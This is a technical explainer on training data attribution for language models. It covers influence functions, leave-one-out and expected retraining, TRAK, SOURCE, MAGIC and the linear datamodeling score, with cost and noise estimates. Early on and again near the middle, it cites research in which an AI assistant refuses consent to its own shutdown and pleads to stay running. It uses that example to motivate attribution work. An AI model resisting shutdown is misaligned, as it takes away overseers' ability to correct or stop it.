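# How to check pretraining data attribution when a large model cannot be retrained

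## What training data attribution claims and why it is hard to check

Training data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a given model output. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) break any such estimate into three choices: the behaviour to explain, the unit of training data to score, and the measure of influence that connects the two. For a language model, the behaviour is usually the loss on a piece of text, which falls as the model gives that text a higher probability. The unit is usually a single document or sequence, although researchers have also scored individual tokens and whole domains. The output under study is called the query, and a document that a method ranks as raising the model's probability of the query is called a proponent. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) preferred this term to "helpful" in *Estimating Training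 Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* because it sounded more neutral.

An example from Anthropic shows why people want such scores. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched part of the pretraining data for proponents of a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to its own shutdown. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top sequences had little in common with the dialogue beyond stray words such as "continue" and "existing". For a model of 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. If the ranking is right, the refusal looks like imitation of fiction, which is a different safety problem from a refusal that the model planned. But the ranking is good evidence only if the scene affected the model's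 response, and Grosse and colleagues did not test this by training a second 52-billion-parameter model without the scene.

The claim behind a score is thus a claim about a model that nobody has trained. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turn this into a criterion: an attribution method is useful insofar as it predicts what the model would have output after training on a different set of data. The simplest version leaves out one document. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define the leave-one-out score of a document m for a query q as

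LOO(q, m) = f(q, model trained without m) − f(q, model trained on everything)

where f is whatever quantity the researcher measures. If f is the loss, a positive score means that the model does worse on the query without the document, so the document is a proponent. Two runs on identical data still end in different models, because of random initialisation and data order, and so Bae and colleagues aim their scores at the average output over such runs.

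*Prototype Language Models* (2026) treats the average over random retraining runs as an important target, but not as the sole ground truth for one particular trained model. Someone investigating a deployed system cares about that system, not about other models that retraining might have produced. A method could be right about the deployed model but disagree with the retraining average, and a test against the average would then give it a lower score.

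### Documents that support an output and documents that cause it

"Attribution" can also mean citing sources, as some search engines and chatbots do, and the two meanings are easily confused. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports the output, from contributive attribution, which finds training data that influenced it. A corroborating source can be a page the model never saw, and it supports a sentence regardless of which model wrote it, whereas a contributing source must come from the training data and have influenced that particular model's output.

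Worledge and colleagues use the running example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. Any astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer. To decide whether a page contributed, they compare the answer with that of a model trained without the page. If the second model's answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", the page contributed. If it is "3,475,000 meters", the page did not, since the meaning is the same. Most work in the field uses a cruder measure, the change in loss, which can be large even when the meaning stays the same.

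The sentence that best supports a fact need not be the one that most influences a model's prediction. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a sentence that states a fact, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The average gain was 0.52%. It was 0.90% when they used proponents, the training examples their attribution method ranked as most influential, although many of these did not state the fact. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top proponent was the biography of a professor with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from the association between names and nationalities. These figures measure the effect of one extra step on a finished model, which is not the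 same as the effect of deleting examples from its training data.

So reading the top-ranked documents is a poor check. Park and colleagues call manual inspection a useful sanity check that is often subjective and unreliable, and they note that in computer vision two images can look alike without either having much influence on how a model treats the other. A reader can just as easily dismiss an influential document because it looks irrelevant. When the 8-billion-parameter model correctly placed the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top proponent was a blurb for a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues put this down to noise, which is probably right, but reading the blurb can't rule out a real influence of a surprising kind.

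### Removing, reweighting and replacing

Even within contributive attribution there are several counterfactuals. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write out three of them, for a measured quantity f and trained parameters θ:

| Change to the data | Quantity | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a document z | f(θ without z) − f(θ), over training randomness | How different the model would be if z had never been there |
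| Reweighting z | the derivative of f with respect to ε at ε = 0, where z has weight 1 + ε | How fast the output starts to change as z counts for slightly more |
| Replacing the mixture w by w′ | f(θ trained on w′) − f(θ trained on w) | How different the model would be with other proportions of, say, code and web text |

If a corpus holds forty copies of a page about the moon, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, because thirty-nine remain. All forty removal scores are close to zero, and so is their sum. Yet training on a new mixture that leaves out the website they came from may remove a fact stated on the page from what the model knows. Pruthi and colleagues object to drop-and-retrain as a definition of influence because near copies hide one another's effects in this way. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that the summed scores of documents do not equal the effect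 of the group, and that an estimate for one kind of change "does not license another".

Reweighting also differs from removal because it concerns an infinitesimal change in a document's weight, while removal takes that weight from one to zero. Grosse and colleagues point out that in the first-order approximation, adding a document and removing it have equal and opposite effects. Real training lacks this symmetry. Adding a second copy of a page the model has already learned may have little effect, while removing the only copy may leave the model without a fact from that page.

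If the number of training tokens is fixed, adding code to the mixture means removing something else, and the measured effect combines both changes. Timing also matters. Matlin and colleagues observe that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, so a document's past contribution is weak evidence for giving the next model more data like it.

### The influence function

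Most attribution methods for large models start from the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that answers the reweighting question and then stretches the answer to cover removal. Give document m a slightly larger weight in training and the best parameters shift a little. Calculus yields the rate of that shift without any retraining, and a second step converts the shift in parameters into a change in the output. In the notation of Bae and colleagues (2024), the score is

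IF(q, m) = ∇f(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(m)

The last factor, the document gradient, lists how the model's loss on the document would respond to a small change in each parameter. The first factor, the query gradient, does the same for the query. If the two gradients point the same way, a small training step that improves the model on the document also improves it on the query. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It gives less weight to directions in which changing the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, and more weight to directions in which they can change with little effect. If f is the query's loss, the score divided by the number of training documents N is the predicted rise in that loss from removing document m from the training data.

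A model with one parameter shows the error in this approximation. The least-squares fit of a single number to the data 2, 4 and 9 is their mean, 5. Without the 9, the fit would be 3, a shift of −2. The influence function predicts a shift of −4/3, because it extrapolates from how the fit starts to change as the 9 is given less weight, instead of refitting. In this toy case, the prediction always equals the true shift times (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of data points, so with a million points it would be off by one part in a million.

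The derivation of influence functions requires a single best set of parameters and a training run that has reached it. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition, because they have many equally good solutions and developers usually stop training early. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared predicted with actual leave-one-out changes in loss. The two agreed well for logistic regression but poorly for a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, where the formula tracked a different quantity. The formula also requires inverting the Hessian, which for 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, too many to store.

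### The methods that recur

The methods that researchers test most often differ mainly in how they get around these two obstacles.

- TracIn, from Pruthi and colleagues, drops the Hessian. At each of several saved checkpoints it multiplies the document gradient by the query gradient and the learning rate, and it adds up the results. The quantity it approximates is the fall in the query's loss during the steps that used the document, so near copies share the credit instead of hiding one another.
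- TRAK, from Park and colleagues, compresses the gradients by random projection and treats the network as if it were a much simpler model, for which a good leave-one-out formula already exists. It needs a handful of trained models.
- EK-FAC is an approximation to the Hessian. It handles each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix out of two small ones, which let Grosse and colleagues compute influence functions for 52 billion parameters.
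- SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues (2024), divides the training run into segments and treats gradients and curvature as stable within each. It can therefore deal with unfinished training and with several training stages, and used six checkpoints in their experiments.
- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, corrects the gradients with statistics that the optimizer already keeps, projects them, scales them to equal length and compares them. It ranked every passage of a 160-billion-token corpus.
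- BM25 is a classical search formula. It scores a document by the query words it contains, with more weight on rare words, and makes no use of the model.

BM25 is the baseline because it ranks documents by word overlap and uses no information about what caused the model's output. If a gradient method scores lower than BM25 on a test, either the method has failed or the test measures textual similarity rather than influence.

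### What the direct test would cost

The obvious way to check any of these methods is to retrain the model without each document in turn and compare the result with the original model. The compute required grows with the square of the corpus size, because a larger corpus means both more runs and longer ones.

English C4, a corpus of web text, contains 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens by Chang and colleagues' count, or about 440 tokens per passage. They trained each of their models on all of it twice. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The estimates below use C4 as an example and assume a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers, and an error of a factor of two in either direction would not change the conclusions.

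The smallest model that Chang and colleagues trained has 154 million parameters. Training it on a million such passages for two epochs takes about 34 minutes. A separate run for each passage would take 64 GPU-years and cost about $1.1 million. A rich laboratory could pay that, but it would learn little about the systems it sells from a model that small.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model once on the whole corpus takes roughly 10,700 GPU-hours and costs $21,000. One run for each of the 365 million passages would take 3.9 trillion GPU-hours and cost nearly $8 trillion. A million GPUs running continuously would need more than four centuries. The corpus is also small, at 160 billion tokens. With ten times as much text of the same kind and the same model, the total cost would be a hundred times higher, because there would be ten times as many runs and each would take ten times as much compute.

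All of this assumes one run per document, but one is not enough because retraining noise can hide the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling attribution to larger models, includes a careful leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, a 2019 language model, with a training set of 1,024 sequences. The experimenters removed 50 randomly chosen sequences one at a time and repeated the whole experiment with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250. Choosing sequences at random kept the test from favouring top-ranked documents, and it was workable because the corpus was so small. In a corpus of 365 million passages, 50 randomly chosen ones would almost certainly be irrelevant to a given query.

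Statistical shortcuts still require training many models. The datamodels method, which Park and colleagues treat as a sort of oracle, involves training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fitting the scores to the results. Chang and colleagues rule out this kind of approach for pretraining large language models, which they describe as expensive to do even once.

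Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. They train a few hundred small models on random subsets of the data and compare the outputs with the sums of the attribution scores, which gives the linear datamodeling score. For language models with open recipes, meaning published data, code and settings, they delete the documents that a method ranks highest, retrain, and measure how much the behaviour changes. They plant their own documents in the training data so that they know beforehand where an output came from. They query a model about facts whose source documents they can identify and check whether the method ranks those documents highest. When they cannot retrain at all, they work on the finished model, for example by taking one more training step on the top-ranked documents and measuring the change in the probability of the query output.

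## Why removing one document rarely gives a usable answer

A leave-one-out comparison trains one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the document in question. Even an investigator who could do both training runs might not get a usable answer, because the two models would differ through retraining noise as well as the missing document. Sources of this noise include initialisation, data order and, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For one document in a large corpus, the noise is usually larger than the effect of removing it.

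Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing one document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that removing the document raises the loss by 0.005 on average. The difference in loss between one run with the document and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.07, fourteen times the effect. An investigator comparing the two runs would get the sign of the effect right only about 53% of the time.

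### Averaging over seeds

The obvious remedy is to repeat the comparison with many seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices) and take the average. This gives expected leave-one-out retraining:

ELOO(q, m) = E[f(q, model trained without m)] − E[f(q, model trained on everything)]

where E is the average over seeds and the other symbols are those of the leave-one-out score. In the language of causal inference, this is an average treatment effect. The training run is the patient, removing the document is the treatment, and f is the outcome. A doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, but a researcher can train twice from the same seed and take the difference. This pairing cancels some of the noise. It can't cancel all of it, because the two runs part ways at the first batch that contains the document, and every later state of the model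 is different.

With S pairs of runs, the standard error of the average difference is σ/√S, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 8(σ/δ)² pairs. If the noise is ten times the effect, that means 800 pairs, or 1,600 runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the cost estimate above, at $21,000 a run, this would cost about $34 million. The resulting models could be used to measure the document's effect on any number of queries, but not the effect of any other document.

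The effect of removing one document is even harder to detect in a larger corpus, because the influence function's prediction for a single document shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of documents. If the noise stayed the same size, a corpus with ten times as many documents would require a hundred times as many seeds.

### How far leave-one-out scores repeat

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much leave-one-out scores depend on the seed. They trained small image classifiers on two easy tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones (1,000 training images) and the letter A from B (about 800). For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image by removing it and retraining from the same initial parameters. They then repeated this from different initial parameters and correlated the two sets of scores.

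The correlation averaged 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters, whereas repeatable effects would give a correlation close to 1. The two lists of the most influential tenth of the images shared 19% of their members for the digits and 12% for the letters, where chance alone would give 10%. TracIn's scores had correlations of nearly 0.8 on both tasks, but this consistency doesn't show that they are accurate, since BM25 also ranks documents identically for every seed.

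K and Søgaard then averaged the scores over 20 models and compared the result with the average over 20 other models. On the digits, averaging raised the leave-one-out correlation from 0.24 to 0.60. The rank correlation reached only 0.13, which suggests that a few images with large effects account for most of the gain. On the letters, the correlation stayed below 0.01 even with averaging.

They concluded that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard, and proposed testing attribution methods on deliberately poisoned training images instead. But their tasks are close to the worst case for leave-one-out retraining. The classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, and removing one of 500 handwritten zeros has little effect because the other 499 provide the same information. Detecting effects this small would take far more than 20 seeds, though a harder task with less redundant data might need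 fewer.

### Pairs with little noise

An average can hide how unreliable the individual comparisons are, so Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, also studied the spread. They treat a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution over the models that the data could have produced, which makes a leave-one-out score a random variable with a mean and a variance. Even if the deployed model is treated as fixed, the score is still random, because retraining without the document could produce many different models.

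They used small datasets so that they could examine every pair of a training image and a test image, which came to 135,000 pairs of handwritten digits and 250,000 pairs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained ten models on each full dataset and ten more with each training image removed, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then ran a t-test on each pair to get a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large if the true effect were zero.

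The average p-value for leave-one-out was 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on the photographs, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the digits, the average fell to 0.025 when all runs started from the same initial parameters and differed only in the order of the data, so most of the noise there came from initialisation. Using a larger model raised the average substantially. It was 0.79 on the same digits for a vision transformer in which only a small set of added parameters was trained, even though every run again started from the same initial parameters. A check on the full set of 60,000 digits, with a sample of 1,000 pairs, gave 0.76.

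These p-values are not literal probabilities. If no training image had any effect and the test were exact, they would spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so averages of 0.69 or 0.79 suggest that the test overstates the noise. This is probably because the runs came in pairs with shared initial parameters, but the variance formula compares every model trained on all the data with every model trained on the reduced data, which adds back differences that the pairing had cancelled. The larger variance is still the relevant one for comparing a retrained model with a deployed model whose exact run can't be reproduced.

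In every experiment with a convolutional network, a simpler design than the transformer, Nguyen and colleagues found some low-noise pairs, where removing the training image had a consistent effect. They found practically none for the transformer. They recommend evaluating and trusting attribution methods only on low-noise pairs.

This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because finding the low-noise pairs takes the same mass retraining that attribution methods are meant to replace. Selecting pairs also introduces a bias. Even if no image had any effect, an exact test with a threshold of 0.05 would pass about 6,750 of the 135,000 digit pairs by chance, and the measured effects in those pairs would be too large. To avoid this bias, an experimenter can choose the pairs with one set of seeds and measure their effects with another.

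Noise caused only part of the disagreement. On the low-noise pairs, the attribution methods correlated better with leave-one-out than on all pairs, but still weakly. The methods agreed more closely with the effect of one additional training step on the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues explain that gradient methods describe a small local change in a model, whereas retraining changes the whole course of training.

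### Removal as a shift in a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, they argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They treat training on a dataset as drawing a model from a distribution, and removing a document shifts that distribution. On this view, a good attribution method predicts the shifted distribution but need not predict the model that a single retraining run produces, so a low correlation with single runs is weak evidence against it. They report that common methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well, but that telling it apart from the full-dataset distribution takes many samples when only one example is missing.

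This view also shows what an average over seeds leaves out. Suppose that with a certain document in the corpus, the loss on a query is 2 in every run. Without it, the loss is 1 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer three ways to measure the document's influence, with X for the measurement when the document is present and Y for the measurement when it is absent:

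| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | E(X) − E(Y) | 0 |
| Variance increase | Var(Y) − Var(X) | 1 |
| Wasserstein influence | Root-mean-square distance between X and Y after matching their values as closely as possible | 1 |

Removing a document might improve the result in half of training runs and worsen it by the same amount in the other half. Expected leave-one-out retraining is the mean influence with the sign reversed, so it gives this document a score of zero. The document still matters a great deal to a developer who will train a new model only once, because without it the result depends on luck.

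At least in small experiments, removing training data can change how much a model's predictions vary from one training run to another while having little effect on their mean. In a regression problem with one input variable, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one training point had the largest effect on the mean prediction and another had the largest effect on the distribution of predictions as a whole. Removing the second point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick images whose removal would reduce the variance while hardly changing the mean, and retraining without those images had the predicted effect.

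Their mathematics also justifies influence functions better than the classical derivation, which requires a single best set of parameters. They prove that if training converges to any local minimum of the loss, and some technical conditions hold, then adding the influence-function shift to a trained model gives an approximate sample from the distribution of models trained without the document. On a small regression task, the correlation between influence functions and differentiating through every training step reached about 90% late in training. Pretraining usually stops well before a minimum, so the theorem only partly supports using influence functions on large language models.

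### A language model with fifty seeds

*LoRIF* applies the distributional view in its GPT2-small experiment, which used the 2,550 training runs mentioned earlier. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked a different sequence. All 51 models started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order, with dropout turned off. *LoRIF* deleted the missing sequence from its batch, leaving seven sequences instead of eight, so that later batches did not shift. For each of 487 queries, it averaged the change in loss over the seeds and ranked the 50 removed sequences by that average. It then compared this ranking with the one from each attribution method, using attribution scores averaged over the 50 models trained on all the data.

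The average rank correlation was 0.397 for the LoRIF method (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408). It was 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, an earlier method that also projects gradients at random but stores them uncompressed. Both are well above zero, so with enough seeds and a small enough corpus, leave-one-out retraining produces a signal that attribution methods can predict.

The intervals are probably too narrow. The experimenters computed them by resampling the queries, which leaves out the uncertainty from removing only 50 sequences and using only 50 seeds. They also did not report how well the average effects from 25 of the seeds agree with those from the other 25. Without that estimate of the highest score a method could reach, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.4 and 1 comes from errors in the methods and how much from noise left after averaging over 50 seeds.

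The full corpus in *LoRIF* has 232,585 sequences, 227 times as many as this experiment used. If the effect of one sequence shrank in proportion and the noise stayed the same, measuring it with the same relative precision would take about 52,000 times as many seeds, or 2.6 million instead of 50. Training on a larger corpus might also be less noisy, which would lower the number, but no plausible correction would make the experiment feasible.

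### Why researchers test groups instead

Removing more documents at once increases the effect by a larger factor than the noise. If a hundred documents shift the output in the same direction and their effects add up, removing them together has a hundred times the effect of removing one, so a researcher needs one ten-thousandth as many seeds for the same precision. In a random group, documents shift the output in different directions, so the effect typically grows only with the square root of the group's size. For a hundred documents, that still reduces the number of seeds by a factor of a hundred.

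Removing groups of documents also reveals effects that removing single documents can't, as with the forty copies of the page about the moon. Using more seeds would not raise the leave-one-out scores of those copies, because removing one copy has almost no effect while the other thirty-nine remain. K and Søgaard give an example without exact copies, in which a classifier's boundary between two classes hardly moves when either of two neighbouring training points is removed but moves completely when both are.

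For these reasons, most researchers now judge attribution methods by their predictions about groups. Bae and colleagues, citing computational and conceptual problems with leave-one-out scores, tested SOURCE on 100 random subsets of the training data, retraining on each subset between 5 and 100 times with different random choices. On tests of this kind, the influence functions of Wang and colleagues reached a rank correlation of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when the scores were averaged over several models. Retraining noise affects group tests too, and the linear datamodeling score needs a correction for it, but the remaining noise is small enough to work with. Others delete the documents that a method ranks highest, a test that *LoRIF* also used with groups of 128 sequences or more.

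Suppose someone wants to know whether the story about the ship's computer Hal made Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model plead against its own shutdown. A good result on random subsets means that the method's scores, summed over very many documents, put retrained models in roughly the right order. An error in one story's score hardly changes such a sum, so the method could do well on this test and still be quite wrong about the Hal story.

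The investigator could instead remove every story in which a machine begs for its life. If the pleading disappeared after retraining, that would be strong evidence that fiction of this kind caused it. Hal's contribution would still be unknown, and it might be zero if a hundred similar stories were enough to produce the pleading without it. Removing one document is more likely to give a usable answer when its content appears nowhere else in the corpus, such as a rare name or a random string, because no other page can take its place. For an ordinary web page, the investigator has to rely on an attribution score whose accuracy researchers have checked only in aggregate.

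## The linear datamodeling score

Most checks on groups of documents use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares the outputs of models retrained on random subsets with the sum of the attribution scores for each subset. The name comes from datamodels, an attribution method that also uses random subsets but trains far more models.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, ignored everything that happens inside a training run. They looked only at which examples went in and what the trained model then did with one query. The procedure has four steps:

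1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed fraction of the training examples, such as half.
2. Train a model on that subset and record its output on the query.
3. Repeat this m times with new subsets.
4. Find a weight for each example such that the weights of the examples in a subset add up, as nearly as possible, to the recorded output.

The last step is a regression:

β = argmin (1/m) Σⱼ (β · 1(Sⱼ) − f(q, Sⱼ))² + λ‖β‖₁

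Here f(q, S) is the output on query q of a model trained on subset S, and 1(S) is a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples S contains. The λ term pushes the weights in β towards zero, because most examples should not affect the output on any given query. These weights are the attribution scores.

For image classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues recorded the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. Recording only whether each answer was right would have lost information about the model's confidence, and a least-squares fit handles yes-or-no data poorly.

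*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* trained 300,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Each run took 17 seconds on one GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could finish in about a week. It used the same models for every query. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted outputs and the average actual outputs was above 0.99. It is surprising that adding up a fixed contribution from each image predicts the result of training so well, because a neural network is far from linear in its inputs.

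For the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost estimate, 300,000 runs on random halves of C4 would cost about $3 billion.

### From fitting scores to testing them

Park and colleagues kept the random subsets but dropped the regression. The scores now come from whichever method is under test, and the retrained models serve only to check them. If τ(q, m) is the method's score for document m on query q, its prediction for a subset S is the sum over the documents in S:

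g(q, S) = Σ τ(q, m), over all m in S

With M random subsets of equal size, the linear datamodeling score is

LDS(τ, q) = ρ( [f(q, S₁), …, f(q, S_M)], [g(q, S₁), …, g(q, S_M)] )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each list of numbers by their ranks and correlates the ranks, so 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The published figure is usually the average over many queries. Some papers add up the scores of the removed documents and reverse the sign, which gives the same ranking because the total over all documents is fixed.

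Suppose a method scores four documents, A, B, C and D, at 4, 1, 0 and −2. An experimenter trains a model on each of the six subsets of two documents and measures the probability that the model gives the query output. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability after retraining (invented) | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 31% | 2 |
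| A, C | 4 | 2 | 34% | 1 |
| A, D | 2 | 3 | 22% | 3 |
| B, C | 1 | 4 | 9% | 5 |
| B, D | −1 | 5 | 12% | 4 |
| C, D | −2 | 6 | 5% | 6 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for six items gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89.

Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough in practice, although retraining noise and a small number of subsets can both distort the result. The same retrained models can be used for every query and every method. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) publish their trained models in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, so that others don't have to repeat the training.

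### What the methods score

Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match the LDS of datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster, both on image classification with CIFAR-10 and on a sentence-matching task with BERT. TRAK also did best on neural networks in the *dattri* benchmark, scoring much better than random. Influence functions with an explicitly computed Hessian did very well on logistic regression but no better than random on neural networks. For neural networks, most of the benchmark's methods beat random scores on LDS, but none did at predicting leave-one-out results.

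Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TRAK, TracIn, EK-FAC influence functions and a measure of similarity between internal representations, varying the fraction of the data in each subset. SOURCE had the highest LDS across the fractions. Because the order of the methods hardly changed, Bae and colleagues reported results for their other tasks with subsets of half the data. Every method's correlation dropped sharply only when the subsets left out just one example.

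The tasks ranged from a digit classifier with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. SOURCE did best on all of them when each method used one trained model, and on all but CIFAR-10 when each method averaged its scores over ten models. It had a particular advantage on models trained for only three epochs, where influence functions did worse than even TracIn. This matters for language models because their pretraining also stops early.

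Much of EK-FAC's weakness seems to come from its approximation of the Hessian. Wang and colleagues iterated from the EK-FAC result to get closer to the exact inverse. On a convolutional network, this raised the LDS from 0.25 to 0.6, although the higher figure also benefits from averaging over several models. The calculation takes hundreds of extra iterations for each query.

None of the language-model results in these comparisons concerns pretraining. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned an already pretrained GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which has about two million words of Wikipedia text. The subsets left out parts of that text, while the pretraining stayed the same. BERT was also pretrained before its experiment began. An LDS for pretraining would be expensive but not absurdly so. At the prices used in the earlier estimate, 100 to 500 runs on random halves of C4 would cost about $20,000 to $100,000 for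 a model of 154 million parameters, and $1 million to $5 million for one of 8 billion.

### MAGIC and the conditions for a score near 1

The classical influence function works from the final parameters, as if training had reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead compute the rate of change exactly by following it back through the whole training run. The calculation starts at the end with the gradient of the query's output. For each earlier step, it restores the model and the batch of that moment and works out how the weight of each document in the batch affected the output through that step. It then passes the gradient one step further back. A document's score is the sum of these contributions, and one backward pass gives the scores of all documents for one query. If wᵢ is the weight of document i in training, the predicted effect of removing a set R is

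change in f ≈ − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, over all i in R

with the derivatives taken at the point where every document has weight 1.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model, where existing methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Ilyas co-authored, repeated the test with 300 retrained models.

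| Source | Model and the training under study | Share removed | LDS of MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, already pretrained, fine-tuned on three collections of instructions | 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.909 |
| Chen and colleagues | Same classifier | 5% | 0.778 |
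| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-parameter language model, already pretrained, fine-tuned on about a million tokens of children's stories | 1% | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | Same language model | 5% | 0.996 |

These values were measured with retrained models that share the original's initial parameters and data order, so they differ from it only because of the missing documents. An ordinary LDS test also includes retraining noise, which no method can predict. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that their version is in one sense harder, because the method must predict one specific model rather than an average. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average, so part of their deficit in this test probably comes from the change of target.

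Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight has a small and roughly proportional effect on the result. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point. MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the documents used in those first steps.

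The share of data removed must also be small. MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full dataset, and the real response curves away from that line as more data is removed. On CIFAR-10, removing 5% of the data instead of 1% lowered the LDS from 0.909 to 0.778.

Finally, each query needs its own backward pass, which costs three to five times as much as training the model. For the 8-billion-parameter model on C4, that would be about $63,000 to $105,000 per query. One pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, so Chen and colleagues tried to spread the cost of each pass over several queries. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their better method reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the language model, both less than two-fifths of the LDS that MAGIC reached with one pass per query.

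The language-model results are close to a perfect score, but they come from fine-tuning, which is a favourable case because the model starts from good parameters and trains on little text. Pretraining starts from random parameters, where smoothness is hardest to get, and C4 has about 150,000 times as many tokens as the stories that Chen and colleagues used.

### Effects that do not add up

The sum in the LDS formula assumes that a document contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training data. The invented probabilities in the four-document example don't fit this assumption. Document C is worth more than B when paired with A (34% against 31%), but less than B when paired with D. No four scores could put all six subsets in the right order, so even without noise, an ideal additive method would have an LDS below 1 on this query.

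A sum of attribution scores can obscure whether a model needs both of two documents to learn a fact or can learn it from either one.

| Documents in the training data | Fact learned if either is enough | Fact learned if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A linear fit to all four outcomes gives each document a score of one half in both columns. The fits differ only in the constant term, which does not affect the LDS. The rank correlation is 0.82 in both cases, which looks good. But removing the first document from a corpus that contains both documents has no effect if either one is enough, and destroys the knowledge if both are needed.

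Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built a task in which groups of training data interact. A small transformer had to apply three arithmetic relations in a row, and 24 groups of training data taught the relations. Groups that taught the same relation could replace one another, but groups that taught different relations were useful only together. The researchers trained a new model on each of up to 1,024 subsets of the groups and fitted several kinds of datamodel to the results.

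On subsets held out from the fit, the linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.687 after 512 training runs and 0.669 after 1,024. Doubling the number of runs hardly helped, so the error came mainly from the assumption that effects add up. The proposed method uses a tensor network, a compact formula that lets many groups interact but limits how complicated the interactions can be. The best version reached an error of 0.071 with 1,024 runs.

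This task was designed to contain strong interactions, and the gains were smaller elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a pretrained language model, on subsets of invented associations between sports and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in held-out results, and a single tensor-network model explained 67%. The spread between repetitions was 5 to 8 percentage points. On a news classification task, simpler nonlinear models did better at most sample sizes. In these experiments the method worked with at most a few dozen groups, so it offers no way to score millions of separate documents.

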